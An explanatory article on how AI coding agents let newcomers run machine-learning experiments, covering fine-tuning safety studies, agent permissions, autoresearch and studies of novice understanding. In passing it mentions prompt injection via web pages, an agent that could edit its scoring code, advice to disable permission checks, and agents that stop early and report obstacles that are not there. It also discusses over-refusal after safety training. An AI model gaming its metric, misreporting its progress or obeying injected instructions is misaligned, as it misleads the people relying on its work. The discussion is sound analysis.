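# How AI coding assistants lower the barrier to machine-learning research

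## What is vibe coding, and what did machine-learning research require before it?

In vibe coding, a person tells an AI system what software they want and accepts the code it writes without reading or fully understanding it. Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and once led AI work at Tesla, coined the term in February 2025. Most writing about vibe coding concerns websites and small applications. The same tools can also write and run experiments in machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

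Such experiments used to require programming, some mathematics and a working knowledge of computer hardware. Non-programmers could rarely attempt them alone. A newcomer to machine-learning research, such as an experienced web developer, might program well but lack the mathematics and hardware knowledge. How much AI tools can help either group depends on what the research involves, and one ordinary experiment shows most of it.

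### One experiment, from question to write-up

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. Other people often adapt a model to their own purposes by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied whether fine-tuning changes how readily a model complies with unsafe requests. Their work is AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to prevent serious harm from them.

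The team had to narrow the question before they could test it. They settled on two small, freely downloadable models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, and on training examples with no harmful content. This stage required more reading than programming. For instance, earlier researchers had disagreed about whether longer fine-tuning made a model more or less compliant, and someone who had not read their work would not have known that the question was unresolved.

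The team used two public collections of instructions paired with answers, Dolly and Alpaca, in versions without safety-related questions. They randomly removed pairs from Alpaca until both collections held 14,624. With other settings fixed, a larger collection means more training steps, which could cause differences between the models that are unrelated to the content. Preparing data this way involves loading files, filtering them and putting each pair into the exact text layout the model expects. It required fluency in Python, the language most machine-learning researchers use, and in its libraries of ready-made code.

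The training code is often short because libraries supply most of it, but the researcher still has to make many choices. Fraser and colleagues set how many examples the model processed before each adjustment (64), the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment (0.00002), and how many times the model went through the whole collection (five). They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that takes less computing power. It trains small added matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) and leaves the original weights (the numbers the model has already learned) fixed. A researcher who knew linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, could work out what a setting changed or trace an error to two matrices with incompatible shapes.

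Then came the training run, which uses compute, meaning processor time, mostly on graphics processors (GPUs) that do many calculations at once. The team ran everything on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and stored the models' weights at reduced precision to save memory. To get that far, researchers used to have to find a machine, install compatible drivers and libraries, and make the model fit. Runs also crash, and a beginner could spend days debugging, which means tracing a failure to its cause. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run five times and saved the model after every pass through the data. Across all their experiments, they had 150 saved versions to test.

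To measure compliance, they gave each fine-tuned model 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a published test set. A separate language model judged whether each reply gave substantial help. The test set's creators had reported 81% agreement between this judge and human raters, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The judge could still be wrong. When one model answered a request for insults with a vague remark about the economy, the judge counted that as compliance. So a researcher had to know to read some of the replies as well as the score.

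The analysis began with a baseline, the simple or existing method that researchers compare a new result with. Here the baseline was each model before fine-tuning, and in every case the fine-tuned models complied substantially more often. The size of the increase was less certain. In the most extreme case, runs that differed only in their random seed (a number that fixes arbitrary details of training, such as the order of the examples) gave compliance rates from 0.73 to 0.82, a gap of about 40 replies on 440 requests.

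Knowing some statistics helped at this point, but a researcher who knew only the basics could be misled. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives about 0.02 for a rate near 0.78 on 440 requests. This formula treats the trained model as fixed, so it leaves out the variation between training runs. Someone who trained one model and applied the formula would overstate the experiment's precision.

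Choosing a second comparison took more thought. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on answers it had generated itself, and these models complied with far fewer unsafe requests than those trained on the original answers. This suggested that the new content, rather than the fine-tuning process, caused most of the loss of safety. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes a similar check for the opposite problem, unnecessary refusals. Training on prompts designed to trick a model made it safer, but also raised its refusals of plain harmless prompts from 4.5% to between 32% and 36% in the larger of two models. On harmless prompts worded like attacks, the rise was at least six times that of a control run. Without the control, the rise could plausibly have been a side effect of LoRA.

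Finally, researchers had to write up the work, stating its limits and giving enough detail for others to repeat it. Fraser and colleagues listed several limits of their own study, including the small size of their models and their use of English alone. Researchers also had to know every training and generation setting in order to report them all, as Fraser and colleagues urged others to do.

### Earlier ways of lowering the barrier

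Before AI systems could write usable code, other tools had taken over parts of this work. Free online notebooks such as Google Colab let people run Python in a web browser on a remote GPU, which removed most of the installation, but users still had to write the program. Shared model libraries such as Hugging Face's let users load a trained model in a few lines of code, but users still had to prepare data, arrange a fair comparison and deal with errors. Automated model selection software tried many models and settings and kept the one that scored highest, but users had to decide what to score and check that the data were sound. Visual tools such as Google's Teachable Machine replaced code with buttons, but only for tasks their designers had foreseen, and users still had to supply good examples. Convenient tools could also hide the method they used. When Fraser and colleagues repeated part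 of their experiment through OpenAI's web page for fine-tuning, it cost $17.42 or $37.95 per model, depending on the data, and the models complied with fewer unsafe requests instead of more. The researchers suspected that OpenAI applied additional safety measures, but it did not specify its training method, so they could conclude little about fine-tuning itself.

### From code completion to coding agents

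AI assistance reached programmers in 2021 as a more powerful autocomplete, according to *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna et al., 2025). A programmer typed the beginning of a line or function, and the tool proposed the rest. This saved typing, but the programmer still had to know how to begin and how to judge the suggestion.

Chatbots, which became widely available in late 2022, could write a whole script from a request in ordinary language. A non-programmer could now get the code for an experiment, but still had to save it in the right place, install whatever it needed, run it and copy any error message back into the chat window. A coding agent does these steps itself. It is a language model that can use tools to read and edit files, run commands, see the results and try again.

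Coding agents existed for some time before people could rely on them. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) judged that they went from often working to mostly working in November 2025. This is one experienced user's impression, and it concerns software work in general. If he is right, most of the careful research available so far on how people use agents may understate what the tools can do now, because it observed them before that date.

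### What Karpathy meant by the term

In his post on X, Karpathy described how he would "fully give in to the vibes" and "forget that the code even exists". He spoke his requests aloud to an AI code editor, accepted every change without reading it and pasted error messages back without comment. If a bug survived that, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He thought the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". Willison (2025) observed in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* that Karpathy was a very experienced programmer who didn't need the help.

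The term soon spread to almost any programming by conversation with AI. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) connects this shift with Collins Dictionary's choice of the term as Word of the Year for 2025. The narrower meaning is more useful for discussing research because it covers only cases where nobody understands the code. Under Willison's proposed test, code that a person has reviewed, tested thoroughly and could explain to someone else is ordinary software development, even if a language model wrote every line. In Harvard Gazette's *‘Vibe coding’ may offer insight into our AI future*, Karen Brennan, who taught a course on vibe coding at Harvard, similarly distinguished vibe coding from ordinary software development by who takes responsibility for understanding the code.

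Writers use different names for the professional practice. *Vibe Coding* (2026) uses "agentic programming" only when programmers let a model write all the code but review it and care about its structure. *Coding With AI* (2025) uses "agentic coding" for handing substantial tasks to autonomous agents, and "AI-assisted coding" for work in which the developer stays closely involved. Karpathy later adopted "agentic engineering" for professional work. He told developers who work this way that they are still responsible for their software "just as before", in a talk quoted in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*.

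Professionals seemed to take that responsibility seriously in late 2025. Huang and colleagues observed 13 developers and surveyed 99 more, all with at least three years' professional experience. The developers planned the work and checked what the AI agents produced. Three of the 13 were working in unfamiliar areas and did not necessarily read the code, but they closely watched the agents' decisions and the program's output. The survey respondents were already interested in AI tools, so their caution probably does not come from dislike of the technology. Nearly all the work was on ordinary software, although one participant was building a machine-learning pipeline and another was improving a prototype for AI safety.

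The line between vibe coding and agentic engineering has since become harder to draw. Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, admitted that he no longer reviewed every line of code, even in software that other people would depend on. He had begun to treat agents as he once treated other teams in a large company, using their work without inspecting it until something broke. This made him uneasy because agents, unlike teams, have no reputation to lose. He could still decide which requests were routine by drawing on 25 years of engineering experience, which a non-programmer who skips the same review lacks.

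Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, similarly concluded that vibe coding redistributes the need for expertise rather than removing it. They analysed more than eight hours of video of programmers doing what they called vibe coding. The programmers scanned code quickly, tested the application and judged when to stop prompting and edit by hand. Everyone in the videos could program, however, so the conclusion may not hold for people who cannot.

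### Three barriers

A newcomer to machine-learning research faces three barriers besides the cost of compute: writing code, understanding methods and knowing what is worth testing.

Coding agents help most directly with writing code. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), Karpathy describes vibe coding a tokenizer in the programming language Rust without having to learn Rust to the level the job required. A tokenizer splits text into the units a language model reads. Karpathy is an expert in language models and already knew what a tokenizer should do, but he relied on the agent to write the Rust code.

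Understanding methods means knowing why Fraser and colleagues needed two collections of equal size, or why one training run was not enough. An agent may take such precautions without being asked and can explain them on request, but a person who does not know to expect them is unlikely to notice when they are missing.

Knowing what is worth testing, which researchers often call research taste, is harder to see from the outside. Fraser and colleagues had planned to study how fine-tuning weakens safety and what might reduce the damage. As they began, they realised they did not know whether two safety scores could be meaningfully compared, so they studied that instead. Code can run perfectly even when the research question needs to change in this way.

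Overcoming one barrier is weak evidence that someone can overcome the others. In Brennan's six-week course, which required no experience of coding or AI, 92 students made their own software. She told the Harvard Gazette that some got stuck because they could not say what was wrong with the AI's output. The course is evidence about software in general, where the maker can at least see that a page looks wrong. Errors were harder to notice in the fine-tuning experiment, because the output was a number between 0 and 1 and neither 0.73 nor 0.82 looked wrong.

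## How does a coding agent turn a plain-English request into an experiment?

A coding agent works in a loop. Its language model reads the user's request and picks an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The software around the model, known as a harness, carries out the action and returns the result as text, which the model reads before picking the next action. *How Claude Code works*, the AI company Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, divides the work into three phases that blend together: gathering context, acting and checking the result. One request can set off dozens of actions, and the user can interrupt at any point.

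### From request to report

In *Code research projects with async coding agents like Claude Code and Codex*, Willison (2025) described a small machine-learning experiment that he requested from his phone. Many older posts on his blog had no topic tags, so he asked an agent to download the blog's database, study the tagged posts and build models that could suggest tags for the others. He named scikit-learn, a library of standard methods, and asked for several strategies without specifying them.

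Given a request like this, an agent first opens the database, lists the columns and looks at some rows, because its code has to match how the data are laid out. Then it makes a plan, such as turning each post into word counts, training a model on most of the tagged posts and testing it on the rest. It writes a program and runs it. If the program crashes, the harness gives the language model the same error message that a programmer would see on screen. If the error is a column that does not exist, for example, the language model might look up the right name, edit the line and run the program again. The user no longer has to paste the message back, and may never learn that there was an error.

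The loop ends when the model judges that it has finished or needs more information. In the scheme described in Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the user then checks the work. Willison's agent produced seven Python files, four files of results and a detailed report, but it left out a web page he had asked for. A newcomer is much less likely to notice a missing baseline than a missing web page.

Agents can also stop too soon. In another project, Willison wanted a text-formatting library to work in a version of Python built for web browsers. The agent stopped halfway and reported that a necessary tool would take too long to run. He told it to run the tool anyway. It then reported that the library relied on a component that was unavailable in that version, so he asked whether it could rewrite the library without the component, and it did. Willison thinks agents can often show that something is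 possible but cannot prove that it is impossible. In research, an agent's report that a method failed may only show that the agent stopped trying. Willison knew enough to push back twice, but a newcomer might have taken the first report as a finding.

### Instruction files, skills and permissions

A new session with an agent starts without the earlier conversation. To avoid repeating themselves, users can put standing instructions in a text file in the project folder, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. A researcher might use this file to specify which data the agent must never train on and how many times to repeat each run.

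The file also helps within a single long session. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so Claude Code summarizes older parts of the conversation when space runs short, and detailed early instructions can be lost. Anthropic therefore recommends keeping lasting rules in the file. A ban on training with the test questions belongs there, because an experiment that broke the ban would still finish and would get a better score.

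A skill is a package of instructions, scripts and specialist knowledge for one kind of task, usually written by someone else. The agent sees a short description of each skill when the session starts and loads the rest only when a task needs it. Like instruction files, skills save the user typing, but they can also supply knowledge the user never had, such as which GPU suits which model. But whoever wrote the skill also makes choices in the user's experiment that the user may not see.

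Permission settings determine what the agent may do without asking. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a command. Another mode lets it edit files freely, but it still asks before most commands. In plan mode, it reads files and proposes a plan without changing the source files. In auto mode, the default in recent versions, a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky, so the agent asks the user few questions. Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before changing it, so the user can undo edits, but it cannot undo actions on other computers, such as starting a paid job.

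Approving commands one at a time gives little protection to non-programmers who cannot read them. They can probably judge a plan in ordinary language more easily. Another approach is to limit the damage an agent could do. Willison gives his research agents full internet access, but only in a separate project that contains nothing secret, because hidden instructions on a web page could trick an agent into leaking private data.

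### Fine-tuning a small model on request

Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025) introduces the company's skill for fine-tuning models on rented GPUs. The user needs both an account with some credit and an access token, a kind of password that lets the agent save models to the account.

Suppose the user then makes a request like the sample in *Codex is Open Sourcing AI models*, a tutorial for a rival agent. The user asks the agent to fine-tune Qwen3-0.6B, a free model with about 600 million weights, on codeforces-cots, a collection of programming-contest problems with worked solutions. The agent should then test the new model and the original on HumanEval, a published set of programming problems, and write a report.

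The agent first checks whether the dataset has the format that the training method expects. Hugging Face's *huggingface-llm-trainer* skill puts the cost of this check at about one cent and blames mismatched formats for more than half of failed training runs. For instance, one training method needs columns named "chosen" and "rejected", and fails on a dataset where they are named "good_response" and "bad_response". The agent can write the code to rename them. The check covers only the format, so a dataset full of wrong answers would pass.

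Next, the agent chooses hardware and estimates the cost. For a model this small it picks a T4, the cheapest GPU on offer, and in Hugging Face's walkthrough it estimated that 20 minutes of training would cost about $0.30. The price has since fallen to $0.40 an hour for the smallest T4 machine, billed by the minute, according to Hugging Face's *Pricing and Billing* in August 2026. At that rate, 20 minutes would cost about $0.13. If testing takes ten minutes per model, which is a guess, then training once and testing both models would take 40 minutes and cost about $0.27. Five training runs, as Fraser and colleagues did for each setting, would bring the total to 160 minutes and $1.07. A model with 7 billion weights might need four to six hours on an A100 at $2.50 an hour, or $10 to $15 per run. These figures exclude what the user pays for the agent.

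In the walkthrough, the agent shows the hardware, time and cost and asks whether to submit the job. But in the skill file, Hugging Face instructs agents to write the script and submit it immediately. A user who wants to approve the spending first can say so in the request.

Once the agent submits the job, training runs on Hugging Face's machines, even if the user closes the laptop. The agent provides a link to live graphs and reads the logs when the user asks for an update. In one example, it reports that training has reached step 850 of 1,200 and that the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the training answers, has fallen from 2.41 to 1.23. A falling loss shows that the model is learning its examples, but only the HumanEval scores can show whether it has improved on other programming problems.

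The skill also covers problems that beginners used to learn about by losing work. Jobs stop after 30 minutes by default, and the rented machine deletes its files when the job ends, so the agent must set a longer limit and save the model elsewhere. If the GPU runs out of memory, the agent can process one example at a time instead of eight and combine the results from eight examples before each weight update. The updates stay almost the same, but training takes longer.

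By the end, the user has made a few decisions and the agent has made many more. Most of the agent's settings below come from the standard script in Hugging Face's skill.

| Part of the experiment | Decided by the user | Decided by the agent unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Model and data | Qwen3-0.6B and codeforces-cots | Whether to hold back examples for monitoring (usually 10%); where to cut off long examples (1,024 tokens) |
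| Training | To learn from worked solutions | LoRA at rank 16; three passes through the data; the size of each adjustment |
| Hardware | Whether to accept the cost, if the agent asks | Type of GPU; time limit; where to save the model |
| Comparison | HumanEval, with the original model as the baseline | Wording of the test prompts; number of attempts per problem; number of training runs |
| Report | To have one | What to include |

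The cut-off at 1,024 tokens could spoil this experiment. If a worked solution is longer than that, the model trains only on the beginning and misses the finished program, which would normally come at the end. Nothing would crash, and the user would still get a plausible score. A user can change any of these settings with one sentence, but only if they know the setting exists.

### How LoRA works

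LoRA appears in the table because the skill's standard script uses it even for a model of 500 million weights, although Hugging Face's announcement describes it as automatic only above 3 billion. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix W. The small matrices that LoRA trains instead come in pairs, B and A, whose product the model adds to W:

W becomes W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models with about 7 billion weights. W then contains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, while A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the model can add them entry by entry. But B and A together contain only 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, which is 0.78% as many as W.

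A reduces a list of 4,096 numbers to 16 before B expands it to 4,096 again, so whatever the model learns in that layer is restricted to what can pass through those 16 numbers. Sixteen is often enough for fine-tuning, which adjusts skills the model already has. A higher rank allows larger changes but requires training more numbers. For a square matrix with n rows, the trained share is 2r/n, where r is the rank, so LoRA saves less on small models. With 1,024 rows and rank 16, the share is 3.1%.

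Most of the saving is in memory. For every number it trains, the computer also stores the latest correction to that number and usually two running averages of past corrections. With LoRA, it stores these extra values only for B and A, although W still takes up memory. As a result, a model with 7 billion weights can fit on a single GPU during training.

The user in the example could finish the experiment without having heard of any of this. Not knowing it would matter if the fine-tuned model scored no better than the original. The training data might be unhelpful, or the rank might be too low for the model to learn from them, and a user who did not know about the rank would probably blame the data.

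### How much time an agent can save

In *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse* (2026), machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel describes giving Gemini Flash 3, a Google model, a basic description of some experiments and pointers to the relevant documentation. The model wrote the scripts, debugged them and launched the jobs in fifteen minutes, for less than $1. Raffel estimated that this would have taken him or one of his students a day or two.

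The comparison leaves out some of the work, since the fifteen minutes seem to cover only the preparation. The experiments were still running when Raffel wrote, and he planned to ask for the analysis and graphs afterwards. He did not describe the experiments or say how he would check them, and the $1 may not include GPU time. He also knew what to ask for and which documentation the model would need.

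Raffel's example is good evidence that agents save experts a great deal of time on writing code and managing jobs. It doesn't support his claim that anyone who can prompt a language model can now do this kind of research competently, because an expert wrote the prompt. He had heard that language models were weaker at coming up with ideas, though he suspected this might soon change.

### Autoresearch

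Raffel still planned to read his results and choose what to run next. With autoresearch, a small project that Karpathy released in March 2026, the agent does this too. Karpathy (2026) explains in *autoresearch* that only three files matter. The first prepares the data and calculates the score, and the agent must not change it. The second defines and trains a small language model, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains instructions in plain language, which the user writes and improves.

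The agent edits the training file, trains the model for exactly five minutes and checks the score. It keeps the edit if the score has improved, discards it otherwise, and then tries another. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight, on a single GPU. Because every run has the same time limit, the runs are comparable even when an edit makes the model larger. The results do not carry over to other hardware, because a faster GPU does more training in the same time.

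The score is the number of bits per byte on text that the model has not trained on. If the model gives probability p to the piece of text that comes next, the program counts −log₂ p bits for that piece. A probability of 1/2 counts as one bit and a probability of 1/8 as three, so better predictions give a lower total. The program adds up the bits and divides by the length of the text in bytes (a byte is roughly one English letter). Dividing by the number of tokens would make comparisons between models less fair, because a model that splits text into longer tokens makes fewer, harder predictions.

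The agent must not edit the scoring code, because it could then lower the score by making the test easier. Karpathy advises users to turn off all permission checks so the agent can work overnight, which leaves the written instruction as the main safeguard.

*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in Karpathy's own trial, the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, or one in every 35 attempts. Together, the 20 changes cut the training time of a larger model by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80 (adlrocha, *Auto-research*). One of them fixed an oversight in the existing code that had left part of the model without regularisation, a technique that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

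An agent that tries hundreds of edits against the same score will keep some that improved it only by chance, because scores also vary with the random seed. The test on the larger model is important because chance alone would be unlikely to speed up a different model by 11%. But Karpathy applied all 20 changes together, so the result does not show how many of them helped.

Other users had mixed success. Tobias Lütke, head of the e-commerce company Shopify, said that 37 overnight experiments improved a model trained on company data by 19%. For another user, 26 of 35 experiments failed or crashed, according to VentureBeat's *Andrej Karpathy's new open source autoresearch lets you run hundreds of AI*. Failures do little harm here because a bad edit wastes at most five minutes and nobody has to diagnose it.

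Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the automated search for good models and settings that companies such as Google had used for years. AutoML systems tend to rely on random variation or evolutionary algorithms. Karpathy replied that his agent was far more powerful because it could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet. The regularisation fix supports his claim, since a search through a list of settings would have found it only if somebody had included it. But a person still has to choose the score and the data, as with AutoML.

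### Questions without a clear score

Autoresearch can run all night because a program can evaluate every result the same way, within minutes and without a person. Karpathy thinks an agent could improve any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that has a more efficient substitute, such as results from a smaller model. The same principle applies to ordinary use of agents. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* advises users to write their checks into a skill, and notes that an agent can verify its own work more easily when the checks are numerical.

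Plenty of useful work fits this description. Willison describes a user who gave Claude Code a research paper by Apple and had it run 90 experiments to make a large model run efficiently on limited memory. Hugging Face has since built ml-intern, an agent that reads papers, repairs data and fine-tunes models by itself. In *ml-intern*, Roucher claims a 22-point gain in ten hours on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The figure comes from the agent's maker, but GPQA is again a test that a program can mark.

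Safety questions often lack such a score, even when they seem to have one. Suppose a user tells an agent to reduce the share of unsafe requests that a model complies with. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score and be useless. The user could add a second score for refusals of harmless requests, which rose sharply after the safety training in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. But then someone has to decide how many needless refusals are acceptable for each unsafe answer prevented, and no experiment can settle that. The agent might also find replies that the language model acting as judge misjudges. Fraser and colleagues found one of their judge's errors by reading a reply, but an automatic loop would not include that check unless someone had asked for it.

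Questions about causes are difficult in another way, because the agent can't identify the best answer by comparing scores. It can search for training data that make a model less safe because each attempt produces a score. To explain why those data have that effect, it needs competing explanations and an experiment whose result depends on which one is right. The agent can propose both and run the experiment, but someone has to judge whether the experiment can distinguish between the explanations.

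## How well do people without training manage, and how much do they understand?

People with little training can often get a coding agent to finish a task, but a finished task is weak evidence that they understand it. Researchers have therefore tested completion and understanding separately. Almost all of their studies cover software in general rather than machine learning, and most participants could already program.

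### Finishing the task

The largest body of evidence is in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic had Claude read each transcript and rate the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, rather than asking users about their skills. The rating depended on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them.

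Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not necessarily of programming. An experienced engineer asking a first question about Rust counts as a beginner, but an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can say exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow and spot a case it gets wrong.

Claude also judged whether users had achieved their goals. Anthropic counted a session as a "verified success" only if the transcript also contained hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request or a user's confirmation that the result was right. Sessions by novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. Novices at least partly succeeded in 77% of sessions, compared with 91% or 92% for the more expert groups. Anthropic adjusted these figures to compare work of similar kind and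 value done in the same month.

The difference was greater when something went wrong. In sessions with clear signs of trouble, such as an error or a failed test, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Novices also got less out of each prompt, which typically led to five actions by Claude, compared with 12 for experts.

Occupation made less difference than expertise. Anthropic had Claude infer each user's occupation from clues such as file names and vocabulary, which worked in about 70% of sessions. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Managers did slightly better than software workers, perhaps because they more often told Claude they were satisfied, which counted as evidence of success.

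Anthropic concludes that knowing the subject matters more than knowing how to code. This favors a lawyer who wants a program to check contracts, because the lawyer knows what a contract should contain. But if the same lawyer wants to fine-tune a language model, the relevant subject is machine learning, in which the lawyer is a novice.

One reason to be cautious about the figures is that Anthropic graded its own product with its own models, and it has a commercial interest in showing that anyone can use it. Another is that the ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts, so they are not independent. A user who asked for tests probably looked more expert, and passing tests then counted towards verified success. A user may also have looked less expert only because the session went badly. Some novices may have succeeded without leaving proof, because they did not know how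 to run tests or save versions of their code.

Anthropic acknowledges that it could not see whether anyone went on to use the code. This is a serious limitation for research because an experiment can contain a silent error, a mistake that lets it finish and give a plausible number that is wrong or does not answer the question. If the user was happy with the number, Claude could have counted the session as a success.

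*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) avoided part of this problem by testing the skills of 100 university students directly in a laboratory study in Zurich. The students explored small working applications, such as a meal planner, then tried to copy or extend them by instructing Claude Sonnet 4. They could see the application but never the code. One of the three applications had deliberately meaningless labels, so students had to describe what it did rather than just name it. A researcher then scored every feature without knowing which student's work it was.

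The students scored 0.45 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Complete copies were possible, since the researchers had built the original applications with the same tool, but the students had limited time. Their scores correlated at 0.39 with a test of computer-science knowledge and at 0.29 with a graded essay that explained a technical idea to a general reader (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one). Together, the two measures accounted for only about 21% of the variation in scores.

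After the researchers allowed for general reasoning ability, the correlation for computer-science knowledge fell to 0.28 but remained statistically significant, while the correlation for writing fell to 0.19 and was no longer significant. The students could not see the code, so knowledge of computer science could not have helped them read it. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computer-science courses may teach people to break a problem into parts, or give them better words for describing what a program should do. The weaker students did not seem to lack practice with AI tools, since those who used language models more often scored somewhat lower (a correlation of −0.26).

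A study like this cannot show that learning computer science would improve anyone's results. The study also included no complete non-programmers, since every student had passed an introductory computer-science course and had already used language models for programming. And the students could check their work by clicking on it, which most people who train models cannot do.

### From software to data science

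As of October 2026, there was no known trial of newcomers doing machine-learning research with coding agents. The nearest equivalent took place in spring 2024 at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, and used a chatbot instead of an agent. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues asked consultants to do data-science work outside their usual skills. More than 60% of them had never coded or knew only the basics.

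The researchers randomly assigned consultants to two groups. One group had ChatGPT (GPT-4) and a short training session on using it for technical problems. The other was trained to use web searches and programming forums. Each consultant attempted two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each, and 487 completed both tasks. The researchers compared their work with that of 44 BCG data scientists who did the same tasks without AI.

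| Task | What it involved | Points below data scientists, without ChatGPT | Points below data scientists, with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Cleaning and combining two sets of data in Python | 63 | 14 |
| Statistics | Finding faults in an AI-written analysis plan and interpreting graphs | 32 | 12 |
| Prediction | Building a model of football results and judging how predictable each match was | 43 | 26 |

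The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could not do any of them correctly by itself. The consultants must therefore have contributed something, even those with almost no coding experience. This makes the trial better evidence than success stories from individual users, who may be unusually able or lucky and seldom report their failures.

The prediction task is the closest of the three to machine-learning research, because the consultants had to choose a method and decide what to measure. It was also where the largest gap remained between them and the data scientists. The gap was not mainly due to a lack of coding skill, since with ChatGPT, consultants who could already code came within five points of the data scientists on coding and statistics but were still 20 points behind on prediction. This fits the distinction between writing code and understanding methods, although the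 scoring may exaggerate the gap. The researchers measured how close each answer was to one of the data scientists' answers, so a sound but unusual model could have lost points.

Today's agents are much more capable than GPT-4 was in 2024 and might do all three tasks with little help, so the scores are out of date. The results from after the consultants lost access to ChatGPT are harder to dismiss. On five questions about probability, machine learning and Python, those who had used ChatGPT did no better than those who had not. The ChatGPT users had also become more confident in the tool. For four problems that GPT-4 could not solve, they put its chance of a correct answer 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the other group did.

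Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a frame that gives its wearer extra strength until they take it off. But the trial lasted a few hours, so it cannot show what people would learn over months of use. It also left out deep learning, the branch of machine learning that produces language models, and did not ask anyone to carry out a whole project.

Detjen, Finster and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing research design in *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments*, although they did not test coding agents. They asked 18 beginners, most with some technical training, to plan a machine-learning experiment for a prepared dataset. The participants could use any help they liked, including ChatGPT. They then revised their plans with a guide that recommended methods based on published evidence.

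The revised plans were better, but scores on a quiz about specific choices of method did not improve significantly. Everyone used the guide second, so part of the improvement in the plans may have come from having more time to think. With so few participants, the study could also have missed a modest improvement on the quiz. Still, the result illustrates a problem for anyone judging a newcomer's work, because a good tool can help a person produce a sensible plan before they can explain why it is sensible.

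### Understanding one's own code

Asking people about code they have just submitted tests their understanding more directly. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) did this with 54 computer-science students at two American colleges. They randomly gave each student one of two assistants, both based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files and let the student accept or reject each change. The other was a chatbot that could not see the files and gave only general examples of up to five lines, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

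The students had 50 minutes to build a web page for a game based on tic-tac-toe. Players took turns placing two symbols at a time on a five-by-five board, and won by filling a row or column. The researchers checked each page against 15 rules, such as whether the game announced the winner. They did not tell the students that they would be asked questions afterwards.

As expected, students with the agent finished faster and met more of the rules. Both groups then answered 12 questions about their own code. Some asked them to recognise parts of it, such as which functions it contained. Others asked what a piece of code was for, or how the page would change if someone altered it. The students with the agent did much worse on these questions, with an average more than 0.80 standard deviations (Cohen's d) below that of the chatbot group. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.80 means the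 average chatbot user understood their code better than about 79% of agent users did.

Agent users did worse on questions about what their code contained and what it was for. The first result is unsurprising, since people who type code themselves have an obvious advantage in remembering it. It also matters less, because a researcher can usually look up the name of a function. The purpose of code is harder to look up when the researcher doesn't understand the code. The exception was questions about how an edit would change the page, on which agent users were not clearly worse.

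In a final task, everyone had 20 minutes to add three features to their game, including a reset button and a new way to win. This time, all the students used the limited chatbot. Those who had previously used the agent did slightly better, apparently because they started with more complete code. But when the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the first version, the students who had written their own were better at extending it.

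The researchers also tested each student's knowledge of web programming before the study. Among chatbot users, those who knew more built more accurate games. Among agent users, prior knowledge made no clear difference to the first version, because nearly everyone did well. In both groups, though, prior knowledge predicted how well students understood their code. A mentor could not have identified the stronger programmers among the agent users from the finished games alone, but asking a few questions about the code would have helped.

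These students had, on average, more than five years of coding experience and had used AI for coding for 16 months. Non-programmers would probably have understood even less, since prior knowledge predicted understanding, but Balepur and colleagues did not test any. The task was also to build a website rather than run an experiment, and GPT-4.1 is an old model by the standards of late 2026. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, which would help people finish but also give them fewer reasons to look at the code.

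Most of the students seemed to know they were giving up some understanding. Agent users rated their own understanding lower than chatbot users did, and these ratings matched their quiz results reasonably well. They still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. One student said, "I didn't have to think at all." Another rarely reviewed the agent's changes despite expecting this to be harmful in the long run.

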